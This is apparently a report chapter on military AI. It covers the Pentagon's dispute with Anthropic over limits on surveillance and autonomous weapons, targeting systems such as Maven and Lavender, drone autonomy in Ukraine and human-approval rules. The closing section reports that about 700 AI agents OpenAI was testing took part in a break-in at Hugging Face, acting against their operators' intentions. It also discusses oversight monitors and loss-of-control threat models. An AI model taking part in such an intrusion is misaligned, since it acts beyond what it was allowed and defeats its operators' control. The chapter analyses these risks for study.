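Anthropic was missing from the May agreements because it had refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which had always been in its terms for the Pentagon. In autumn 2025, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". The company gave up most of them but kept those two.

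Like Anthropic, OpenAI faced this demand. The Pentagon asked it to accept "all lawful uses" before ChatGPT could join GenAI.mil, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). On 9 January 2026, the Department of War ordered officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days.

The department's head, Pete Hegseth, met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said he had many other suppliers who had never raised them. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it didn't, he would designate it a *supply chain risk*, a label for suppliers that endanger national security, or use emergency powers to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

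Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, Hegseth announced the designation, and OpenAI reached its own deal for classified networks. On 6 March, the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

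### Each side's reasons

Anthropic wanted the limit on surveillance because it thought the law was too weak. Amodei (2026) explains in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant. A person's phone location, shopping and reading reveal little separately, but the government could use AI to combine them into a detailed picture of that person's life. It could do this for everyone without breaking a promise to use AI lawfully.

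The company objected to autonomous weapons on grounds of reliability. Amodei wrote that weapons that choose and attack targets without a human might prove critical to national defence, but that today's models were not reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving the models, and says it did not accept. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher at Cambridge, told The Intercept that such red lines are hard to reconcile with the companies' contracts to develop "autonomous systems". The contracts are compatible with the red lines if the systems are unarmed or a human approves each attack, but their vague wording makes this hard to check.

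The Pentagon mainly argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that commanders face "operational uncertainty" if a vital supplier keeps control over lawful uses. For example, if a base used Claude to coordinate its defence against drones and lawyers couldn't agree whether the system counted as a fully autonomous weapon, the base commander would want the question settled before an attack.

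Anthropic could not have switched that system off. Anthropic's limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them and could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. It could have complained, sued or ended the contract. The government at first argued that Anthropic might have secret access to its models after delivery, but largely abandoned this claim in court. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings people can't inspect. It still argued that officials no longer trusted the company.

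### The court cases

The Pentagon designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company had to sue in two courts.

| Date in 2026 | District court in San Francisco | Appeals court in Washington, D.C. |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Blocks the first designation and the wider federal ban for the time being | |
| 8 April | | Refuses to suspend the second designation |
| 27 August | Rules that the first designation and the wider ban were unlawful | |
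| 25 September | | Upholds the second designation by two votes to one |
| 13 October | | Anthropic asks the full court to rehear the case |

The two courts viewed the dispute very differently. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to force Anthropic to supply Claude days before calling the company a risk, and that officials had kept negotiating with it after the ban. In Washington, the court's majority found that the Pentagon had "ample support" for treating Claude as a security risk. In April, the same court had weighed "financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing the military's AI supply in wartime, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

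The September ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it. Anthropic argues in its petition that this gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). On 20 November, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal against Judge Lin's ruling.

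### Did the Pentagon remove a safety limit because of rivals?

The military account predicts that officials will waive safety limits on military AI and cite a rival's progress as the reason. The dispute fits the prediction about waiving limits better than the one about the reason.

The Pentagon removed a limit when it dropped a supplier whose contract ruled out two uses and signed others on broader terms. But OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company kept the same two limits and added a third, on high-stakes automated decisions. The weapons clause is weaker than it sounds, because it stops the Pentagon from using OpenAI's models to direct autonomous weapons independently only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon writes its own policy, so it could in principle remove that requirement. OpenAI replies that its contract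 refers to the rules as they stand today, so later changes would not loosen it.

OpenAI relies more on technical barriers. It runs its models in its own cloud, with its own safety filters, and does not install them on drones or other equipment. A drone that has lost its radio link can't reach the cloud, so it couldn't use ChatGPT to pick a target. But software in a data centre could still choose targets and send them to connected weapons. The filters and OpenAI's staff would have to catch that misuse.

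The Pentagon also kept its own rules on autonomous weapons. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that the January strategy leaves out ethics but does not rescind the long-standing preference for meaningful human control. The Pentagon did reject an extra limit set by a private company. A March 2026 report by the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal think tank, describes a more direct loss of safeguards. It found that the Pentagon had sharply cut its central efforts to test major weapons and assess the risk to civilians.

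Officials cited a rival's progress as a reason only in general terms. The January strategy, which ordered the "any lawful use" wording, refers to an "AI arms race" and adversaries but doesn't name China. During the dispute, officials talked mostly about who was in charge. Trump called Anthropic a "woke company", and a senior Pentagon official said of Amodei, "it's ideological", according to Axios' *OpenAI reaches agreement with Pentagon to use AI models* (2026). Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, said military authority belonged to the president and the Pentagon, "not a tech company", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

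These reasons would make sense even if no other country had military AI. A health ministry, for example, might also refuse to let a software company decide which legal treatments its hospitals could offer. The companies were more explicit about foreign rivals than the officials arguing with Anthropic were. OpenAI justified its deal partly by saying that potential adversaries were adding AI to their systems, and Amodei opened his refusal by stressing the need to defeat "autocratic adversaries".

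The episode is still somewhat more likely if the military account is right, because a government in a hurry has more reason to reject a supplier's limits. A likelihood ratio of 1.5 or 2 in favour of that account seems reasonable. A higher ratio would require evidence that the Pentagon later used AI for something Anthropic had ruled out, and did so because a rival had already used AI that way.

### Replacing Claude

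On 10 September 2026, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said that about 90 per cent of the Pentagon's classified work had moved from Claude to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month. He told reporters that work on Maven, Palantir's military intelligence and targeting system, had moved months earlier. According to Vincent, he also said that Maven's users preferred the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok much faster. Michael had an obvious interest in describing the move as a success, but the remaining 10 per cent had missed the 180-day deadline at the start of September.

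The military could not stop using Claude on the day of the ban. The Intercept cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that US Central Command used Anthropic's models in the bombing of Iran, including to identify targets, despite Hegseth's order. Amodei (2026) writes in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that, to prevent a sudden gap, Anthropic offered to keep supplying its models at nominal cost, with help from its engineers, for as long as the switch took. A supplier that went bankrupt or had a serious security breach might be unable to keep supplying its models.

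The Pentagon replaced a supplier within about six months, partly during a war, which shows that it didn't depend on one company, but not that it could manage without AI. For example, an intelligence office might receive 2,000 reports a day and use Claude to summarise them for ten analysts. If the office switched to ChatGPT, the analysts would still get 2,000 summaries. If it had no AI, and each analyst could read 40 reports a day, the office would get through only 400. The Pentagon has switched suppliers, but there is no public sign that it has tried working without AI on any scale.

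So the migration is weak evidence of the kind of reversibility that matters for loss of control. It does have some value for safety. Michael called relying on a single model a mistake, and a commander with several models can drop a faulty one, as long as the others don't have the same fault.

The Pentagon's ability to swap suppliers also makes it harder for any of them to insist on safety. Hegseth could reject Anthropic's limits because he had other suppliers to choose from, and OpenAI signed on the day the deadline expired. The automated companies in Critch's story had the same problem. Suppliers could resist better if they all insisted on the same limits, but a single defector could undermine that effort.

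A law would be more effective. Under contracts that allow "all lawful purposes", the law is the main limit on what the military may do with AI. If Congress banned a use, the ban would apply to every supplier's model, and the Pentagon could not avoid it by switching to a more cooperative company.

### Defence income and commercial income

The contracts of 2025 are small compared with the companies' other business. If the Pentagon spent the full $200 million on each contract over the two years, each company would get $100 million a year. That is less than 0.025 per cent of the 2025 revenue of Google's parent company, Alphabet, which was more than $400 billion, and a little under 1 per cent of OpenAI's, which was about $13 billion. Anthropic says that it gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off companies linked to the Chinese Communist Party, which is more than it could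 have earned from the Pentagon contract in a year.

The true shares may be larger, since payments for classified networks are secret. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) found that the Pentagon had earmarked more than $5.8 billion in the last fiscal year for nine companies with links to its AI programmes. That figure covers all their defence work, so it probably includes a lot besides AI models.

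Even a small defence contract can matter a great deal, because the harm an AI system can do has little to do with its price. A model that helps choose targets might cost less than one that answers customers' complaints.

The government also has much more influence over these companies than its spending alone would give it. Hegseth's original order would have stopped every defence contractor from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. For example, if a manufacturer of fighter aircraft also paid Anthropic $50 million a year to help design passenger jets, it would have had to drop Claude or lose its Pentagon work. A few such customers would be worth more to Anthropic than its own defence contract. The formal designation was much narrower, and Judge Lin ruled that the wider ban was illegal, but other AI companies have seen what a dispute with the Pentagon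 might cost them.

The revenue figures also suggest that military contracts don't fund the most capable general models. If the Pentagon cancelled all four contracts of 2025, Google would lose little revenue and would still have strong commercial reasons to build a better model. The January strategy likewise describes the military race as "fueled by the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" and calls for taking advantage of the hundreds of billions of dollars that private investors are putting into AI.

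### Shared models

Armies and companies buy versions of the same models, so progress in one sector quickly reaches the other. A bank's spending on Claude or ChatGPT helps pay for a model that the military could not have afforded to develop by itself. A flaw in that model could also affect both customers at the same time. If it tends to treat forged documents as genuine, for example, the bank might approve a fraudulent loan and an intelligence office might accept a fake report of troop movements.

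This gives some support to the theory that the civilian and military pathways are the same. Telling them apart requires comparing what each customer lets the same model do and which checks remain.

Claude is a rare case in which commercial and military versions of the same AI can be compared. The commercial version has safeguards that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the version for national security users had only a monitor that scored the risk of each prompt but could not intervene, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The military version therefore had weaker automatic checks, as expected under the military account.

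But weaker checks by the supplier don't always mean that the model has more autonomy. An officer might read everything the military version writes, while a company lets the civilian version, with its stronger checks, email customers unsupervised. To compare the two sectors properly, outsiders would need to know how often someone at the Pentagon reviews Claude's work, or now ChatGPT's, before acting on it. The contracts released so far don't include that information.

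## Autonomy in weapons, targeting and command

How often people review an AI system's work matters most when that work leads to an attack. AI can play several roles in an attack. Suppose an army wants to destroy a missile launcher hidden near a town. A *decision-support system* finds the launcher in satellite images and recommends it as a target, and an officer decides whether to strike. An *autonomous weapon*, such as a drone sent to search the area, finds the launcher and attacks it without further human action. AI used in *command* compares the launcher with other targets and works out which unit should attack it, when and with what. Only the drone in this example kills without a person's approval, though headlines often call all of these systems AI weapons.

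### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known account of AI target selection is +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024), which described a system that the Israeli army used to pick out suspected militants during the war in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham based the report on the testimony of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. Fortune (2024) said it could not verify their claims.

According to the officers, Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with militants. People with high scores became potential targets, and the list at one point held as many as 37,000 names. The data behind the scores included some civil defence workers, so the system may have treated similar people as militants. Human Rights Watch (2024) also describes these ratings and a second tool, "Where's Daddy?", which was meant to show when a target was in a particular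 place so that the army could attack there.

Early in the war, the army let officers adopt Lavender's lists without checking why each person was on them, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). In testimony reproduced by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, one officer recalled spending 20 seconds on each target, dozens of times a day, with "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". Officers mostly used that time to confirm that the target was a man.

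Confirming that each target was a man would have missed most errors, because it would have removed the women but left all the men whom Lavender had wrongly listed. The officers said the army knew that Lavender was only about 90 per cent accurate. If that means nine in ten people on the list were militants, a list of 37,000 included about 3,700 who weren't.

The length of the list doesn't fully explain why the checks were so quick. At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Spending an hour on each would take 37,000 hours, or about 230 officers working 40 hours a week for four weeks. An army at war could probably find that many officers. If the testimony is accurate, commanders chose a quick check when a much better one was possible.

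The Israeli military said it "outright rejects" the claim that it had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. A report in the AI Incident Database also quotes the military's rule that analysts must examine each target independently. The testimony could be accurate even if that rule existed, since an officer could break it or spend only 20 seconds examining a target. The six accounts are strong enough to take seriously, but they don't establish how long the practice lasted or how many units followed it.

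Lavender did not attack anyone by itself. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* says Israel was not relying on fully autonomous weapons, and that AI helped the army generate more targets in a day than its staff could in a year. The military account predicts such pressure on human approval but attributes it to the need to keep up with a rival's AI. Hamas had no comparable AI, and the officer who described the 20-second check said it "saved a lot of time". A race between great powers fits this case less well than Kempkey and colleagues' argument that smaller wars can speed up the use of AI.

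### Maven, from drone footage to the war with Iran

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it had far more drone footage than its analysts could watch. The software has since grown into the Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and which draws on satellites, radar, intercepted signals and documents. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, estimates that it has about 80,000 users. An attack can now go from start to finish on one screen:

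1. Image-recognition software marks a possible target in live footage with a yellow box.
2. An analyst checks the label.
3. The user selects the target, and Maven ranks the available aircraft and weapons by factors such as distance, fuel and time to strike.
4. The user chooses one, orders the strike and watches the result.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said these steps took eight or nine separate systems before Maven. Language models, including Anthropic's Claude, were added later. CSIS quoted an unnamed official who credited them with a fivefold increase in targeting speed, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. Nobody has published data to support those figures.

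The largest test came on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) gives the White House's target total for the first 38 days, and Al-Monitor (2026) reports the pace after three weeks. Dividing the time by the number of targets gives a rough idea of how fast approvals must have come.

| Period | US targets struck | Average interval between targets |
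|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | More than 1,000 | Under 90 seconds |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 a day | 3 to 5 minutes |
| First 38 days | More than 13,000 | About 4 minutes |

The Pentagon has not published how long officers spent on each decision, which these intervals don't measure. If thirty teams worked at once on the first day, each could have spent over 40 minutes on a target. Planners had probably also studied many of the targets for months. Maven's contribution is uncertain too. CSIS says the first day's total was ten times what was possible before Maven, but the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on the system's performance. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) says it is unclear exactly how US forces used it.

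On paper, human approval of US strikes involves several steps. Defense One (2026) describes a process in which intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike, such as schools. A specialist matches targets to weapons, a lawyer tells the commander the likely consequences of various strikes, and other staff turn the result into a plan. Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands US forces in the Middle East, said in March that humans always make the final decision, according to Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets*.

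If an officer, a lawyer and a weapons specialist all rely on the same outdated map, they can all make the same mistake, and their three approvals amount to one check. On the first day of the war, American missiles hit a primary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The building had once belonged to a military base. According to Klare, a preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps did not show the change, and that the site went onto an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision.

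How far AI was to blame remains unsettled. In March, officials told *The New York Times* that human error was the likelier cause. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a later Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an unreleased review told Bloomberg that the causes included overreliance on AI, old intelligence and staff cuts. By their account, AI was one of several causes, though the headline names only AI. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) says Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site. A person may well have made the final decision, as the retired general David Petraeus believes, but may have had no up-to-date information that gave them grounds to refuse.

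Central Command then tightened its targeting procedures and expanded AI's role in verifying intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). More AI might well have helped at Minab, because software can compare thousands of old maps with recent images faster than people can. But AI now helps to check the targets that AI helped to find, so the same fault could affect both steps.

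Claims that AI makes bombing more precise also need evidence. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early US use of military AI in Somalia and found no sign that it had reduced harm to civilians.

The Iran war has so far given little support to the premise that speed decides battles. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers nearly nine months after the first strikes. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". Faster targeting may still win individual battles, and armies will buy it for that reason. But a commander who learned from the war that the extra speed had gained little would have less reason to give up human checks for it.

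### Twenty people instead of two thousand

Maven may have a more lasting effect on staffing. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of the 2003 Iraq invasion's targeting cell, which many experts consider the most efficient in US history. CSIS reports that the corps did this with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 in the earlier cell.

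If the army reorganised around the smaller number of people, it could not easily go back. It might find a serious fault in Maven during a war, and switching to another company's language model would not fix a fault in how Maven combines its data. Training 2,000 people to do the work by hand would take months, while the enemy kept fighting. The army would have lost skills, as in the civilian account, while being exposed to attack, as in the military one.

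The comparison comes from an exercise, and the army presumably still employs many people who could do targeting work without Maven. But the Pentagon is committing itself to the system. In March 2026, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered that Maven become a *programme of record*, which gives it a lasting place in the budget. The memo quoted by CSIS calls for making "AI-enabled decisionmaking" the cornerstone of plans to connect sensors and commanders across all the forces.

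### Drones in Ukraine

Autonomous weapons have had their main test in Ukraine, where both sides use millions of small drones. A pilot usually steers an attack drone by watching video from its camera. Radio jamming often cuts the link just before impact, when the drone is close to the enemy's jammers and low enough for hills or buildings to block the signal. Engineers responded with *final guidance*, in which the pilot picks a target on the screen and software steers the drone for the last few hundred metres or more.

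| Type of control | What the person does | What the drone does | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote piloting | Steers until impact | Follows commands | The usual method for small attack drones |
| Final guidance | Chooses the target | Tracks it and completes the attack | Widely reported, with orders in the tens of thousands |
| Coordinated groups | Sets the target area and authorises the attack | Share out the work and time their strikes | More than 100 missions with one Ukrainian company's software by September 2025, according to *The Wall Street Journal* |
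| Independent selection | Launches the drone into an area | Finds, chooses and attacks a target | Claims about a few models, such as Ukraine's Saker Scout and Russia's V2U, with no reliable count |

The claims that drones select their own targets come from interested parties. Saker's developer, which wants to sell its drones, told *New Scientist* in 2023 that they had carried out some attacks this way. In 2025, Ukrainian military intelligence, which may want to stress the threat, described the Russian V2U as selecting its own targets. Both claims are plausible, since a small computer can now easily recognise a tank, but they don't show that either army relies on such attacks.

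Armies have a strong incentive to use final guidance. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that it raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. An increase from 15 to 75 per cent would cut the average number of drones needed for each hit from nearly seven to less than one and a half.

Neither the Ukrainian nor the Russian army publishes the share of its drones that can finish an attack on their own. In July 2025, the American-German company Auterion said it would supply Ukraine with 33,000 guidance kits, enough for less than 1 per cent of the roughly 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy that year. Other companies also sell such software, so the true share was probably higher, and it may have risen a lot since. But these figures do not support the popular view that drones that choose their own targets already run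 the front line.

Jamming has also led armies to use drones that keep the pilot in control. Since 2024, Russia and Ukraine have both flown large numbers of drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't affect. The cable adds weight, limits the range and can snag, so it doesn't suit every mission. Still, the military account rests on the assumption that a force under pressure will give up human control to stay effective, and these drones have helped two armies under extreme pressure stay effective without doing so.

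With final guidance, the pilot still sees and chooses the target, as a soldier does before firing a guided missile, but loses the chance to call off the attack if a child runs into view in the last seconds. A drone that selects its own target also removes the pilot's choice of target, and nobody may know afterwards why it chose a particular vehicle. In *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, Livingstone (2026) reports that a Ukrainian drone developer saw a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare in the Minab strike.

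### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and what is appropriate depends on the weapon and the situation. The directive doesn't require a human to approve every attack, although many people believe it does. A commander might instead exercise judgment by deciding to send an autonomous weapon into an area with no civilians.

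The directive also requires realistic testing, and it requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts some weapons from this senior review, including defensive systems that protect ships and bases against sudden attacks while a person supervises, and *semi-autonomous* weapons, which attack only targets that a person has selected. A drone with final guidance would normally count as semi-autonomous. The deputy secretary can also waive the senior review if there is an urgent military need.

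The Pentagon revised the directive in January 2023, mainly by adding its principles for the ethical use of AI and clarifying the review process. That version was still in force in February 2026, when the Pentagon's agreement with OpenAI cited it by date. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any change, so officials would find it difficult to change the policy secretly. But the directive is policy rather than law, so the Pentagon's new waiver board could waive its requirements.

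The directive's larger weakness is its focus on weapons. An American unit could use a list like Lavender's, approve each name in 20 seconds and bomb the targets from an ordinary aircraft. The senior review would not apply, because no autonomous weapon would be involved. The laws of war would still require the unit to take feasible precautions to verify its targets, but nobody would have to approve the software that chose them the way officials must approve an autonomous weapon.

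### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Pete Hegseth announced a new military command for drones and robots. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that it will have powers like those of the army or navy to train people and buy equipment. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes a memo of 30 November that aims for the nomination of a commander by 7 January and a first working version by 1 October 2027. A command of this type requires legislation, but the memo says Hegseth can delegate the powers he already has if Congress doesn't act in time.

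The command's name suggests more autonomy than the plan does. The memo tasks the command with building cheap "unmanned capabilities", a phrase that also covers vehicles a pilot steers by radio. Vincent's reports on the announcement and the memo mention no change to the rules on human approval. Like Hegseth, a Senate committee wanted a command for robot warfare, and *Senators want a new robot warfare-focused combatant command* (Novelly, 2026) reported that it had proposed one in June.

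Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that the Pentagon wanted $54.6 billion in 2027 for its Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from $225.9 million. According to Breaking Defense (2026), the group took over Replicator, an earlier programme to buy thousands of cheap drones, particularly for the Pacific. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) confirms $53.6 billion of the request. The remaining $1 billion may be in the ordinary budget, which that document doesn't cover.

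| What the $53.6 billion would pay for | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Drones and other uncrewed vehicles | $16.9 billion | 31% |
| Defence against enemy drones, at more than 250 sites | $14.4 billion | 27% |
| Supply sites, containers and transport | $13.5 billion | 25% |
| Software that lets machines work together | $4.5 billion | 8% |
| Staff, training and exercises | $4.3 billion | 8% |

Only about a twelfth of the request is specifically for autonomy software, and more than a quarter is for shooting down or disabling other people's drones. The apparent 237-fold increase is misleading because some of the money would previously have appeared under other headings. A Pentagon official told Task & Purpose that the request brings together "all unmanned efforts", from procurement to training. The overview also describes the $53.6 billion as a "multi-year investment" in one place and as the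 requirement for 2027 in another.

Congress may not provide the money. The whole amount is in a $350 billion request that depends on *reconciliation*, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a budget bill by a simple majority. Myers (2026), in *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*, reports that the new command's start-up money was to come from the same bill. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says*, reports that Hegseth was still seeking $50 billion through reconciliation in mid-October. In November, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen".

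A smaller sum could still come through the ordinary defence budget. *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes a plan to move nearly $69 billion of the request there, with priority for missile defence, drones and munitions. Paying for the drone request in full would take more than three-quarters of that. In June, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails* (Freedberg, 2026) had already reported that the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, suggested cutting expensive traditional weapons if the reconciliation bill failed.

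The request is good evidence that American leaders want many more drones, but weak evidence that they have given up control of them. Their stated reasons are both military and economic. Hegseth presented the command as a response to advances in drone warfare and drew lessons from Ukraine, while the memo refers to "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive weapons with cheap ones. Fear of a rival is presumably behind the hurry.

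### China's programmes

China said in its 2019 defence white paper that "intelligent warfare" was on the horizon, and its armed forces have since shown drones, robot dogs and uncrewed vehicles in public. In October 2025, Reuters examined Chinese patents, research papers and procurement notices and found interest in drone swarms that recognise targets and in planning tools that use models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Researchers at one university said their system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds. However, patents and procurement notices show what an army wants and don't prove that it has deployed it, and researchers testing their own system have a reason to present it favourably.

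China hasn't fought a large war since 1979, so there is no evidence like that from Gaza, Iran or Ukraine. Outsiders can't tell how much autonomy its commanders would allow in combat. This is a serious gap in the evidence for the military account, which depends on what each rival does or believes the other is doing.

China's diplomatic position on autonomous weapons places few limits on its armed forces. A paper that China submitted to United Nations (UN) talks in 2022 called for a ban on "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It listed five characteristics of such weapons: they are lethal, act without human intervention throughout their mission, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately and learn in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to be banned, almost any drone that can be switched off would still be allowed.

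### Command and nuclear weapons

AI already advises commanders. According to Klare, Maven identified which US unit was best placed to strike a target in Iran and generated courses of action, including the direction of attack and the munitions. A commander who can choose only among three plans proposed by the software still makes the decision, but the software limits the options. There is no public evidence that any country lets AI order its forces into battle. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, warns that as these tools become normal, forces may give up human consideration for speed.

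The clearest limits that governments have declared on military AI concern nuclear weapons. On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use these weapons. The United States, Britain and France had made similar commitments in 2022, and in December 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for human action in carrying out a president's decision about using nuclear weapons.

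The Lima statement is short, has no means of verification, and covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, who then commanded US nuclear forces, said in 2024 that AI would help process information but must never make the decision. Yet the information can largely determine the decision. If an AI warning system reported a hundred incoming missiles and a president had six minutes to respond, a human would still decide whether to retaliate, but the outcome would depend heavily on whether the warning was true. Stanislav Petrov prevented an error of this kind in 1983 because he had reasons to doubt the computer. An agreement that preserved a human check like his would have to cover early warning, for example by requiring a second system with different sensors to confirm an attack.

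Even so, the statement counts against the strongest form of the military account. The two main rivals publicly accepted the same limit while relations were poor. Each gives up little by keeping to it, because submarines that survive a first strike can retaliate later. States should find restraint easier where they can wait for a human decision and still respond. They should find it harder in air defence against fast missiles, where waiting can mean responding too late.

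### The Geneva talks

Governments have been much slower to agree on conventional weapons. They have discussed autonomous weapons under a UN arms convention in Geneva for 13 years. On 21 November 2026, they agreed to start developing international rules, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). Experts have two years to draft a text, but governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

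Military technology can change a lot in two years, which is about how long Ukraine's drones took to go from ordinary radio control to mass orders of final guidance. The convention also works by consensus, so one government can block or weaken a text. But the decision shows that military rivals can still agree to negotiate, which they would be unlikely to do if each thought any limit meant defeat.

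What the rules cover will matter as much as their legal form. Rules that covered only weapons that choose their own targets would exclude Lavender and most of the drones in Ukraine. A rule requiring that people have enough time and information to make a real decision would cover both, but inspectors would find compliance very hard to check. A more practical rule might require armies to record how long each approval took, what the officer looked at and how often officers refused, and to keep those records for investigators.

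### Has human approval disappeared?

Armed forces have mostly kept human approval of lethal force in their rules, but its value in practice varies widely. In Gaza, according to the officers, approval became almost meaningless for many targets because the person giving it had neither the time nor the information to disagree. US procedures were much fuller, but Minab shows how little they can achieve when every step relies on the same bad data. In Ukraine, pilots still choose most targets and have lost control mainly over the end of the flight. There have probably been attacks in which a drone made the whole decision, but nobody outside the armies can measure how many.

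The prediction that armies would remove human approval by 2026 was therefore mostly wrong about formal permission and partly right about real judgement. The most useful missing figure is the rejection rate, the share of proposed targets that officers turned down. If one in ten of Lavender's targets was wrong and officers rejected about one in ten, their review might have been working, but it couldn't have been if they rejected one in a thousand. We would also learn far more about human review from Maven's rejection rate than from the number of targets it helped to strike.

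Driverless cars have more formal autonomy than targeting systems. A Waymo brakes without anyone's approval, while an officer still has to approve a strike on an Iranian radar station. This slightly favours the civilian account, but the stakes favour the military one, because a faulty approval in war can kill a hundred people at once. Approval weakened in Gaza because AI made more decisions than people could check, which is the mechanism described in the third premise of the civilian argument. It happened faster there because of the war.

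### Does narrow AI matter for loss of control?

Most AI in weapons is *narrow*, meaning it does one task, such as recognising a vehicle. A drone with this software can't make plans, copy itself or resist being switched off, and its battery usually runs out in less than an hour. If a whole batch malfunctioned, the results might be horrific, but commanders could ground the drones and keep control.

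Narrow AI could contribute to a loss of control if two countries' systems reacted to each other. The "flash war" that Hendrycks and colleagues describe would need only simple software with permission to retaliate. Ukraine is a poor test of this danger, because the two sides are already at war and a small drone's mistake there seldom changes what either government does. A much better test would be a border where both sides had armed their automated defences but neither had started shooting.

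The systems that plan and rank attacks are more relevant to loss of control than the drones are. Some of them now use general models, they affect thousands of decisions at once, and they could leave an army without the staff to do the work any other way. The test proposed earlier for companies, whether the organisation could manage for a month without AI, also applies to armies. The 18th Airborne Corps could find out by running its next targeting exercise with Maven switched off.

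## Recorded failures of control and what followed them

The largest recorded case of AI systems acting against their operators' intentions happened inside an AI company. In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, which runs a website for sharing AI models and data. Businesses that buy AI have had smaller failures, and armed forces have disclosed very few. This pattern is consistent with humans losing control first inside AI companies, but it also depends on who looks for failures and who publishes them.

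### The attack on Hugging Face

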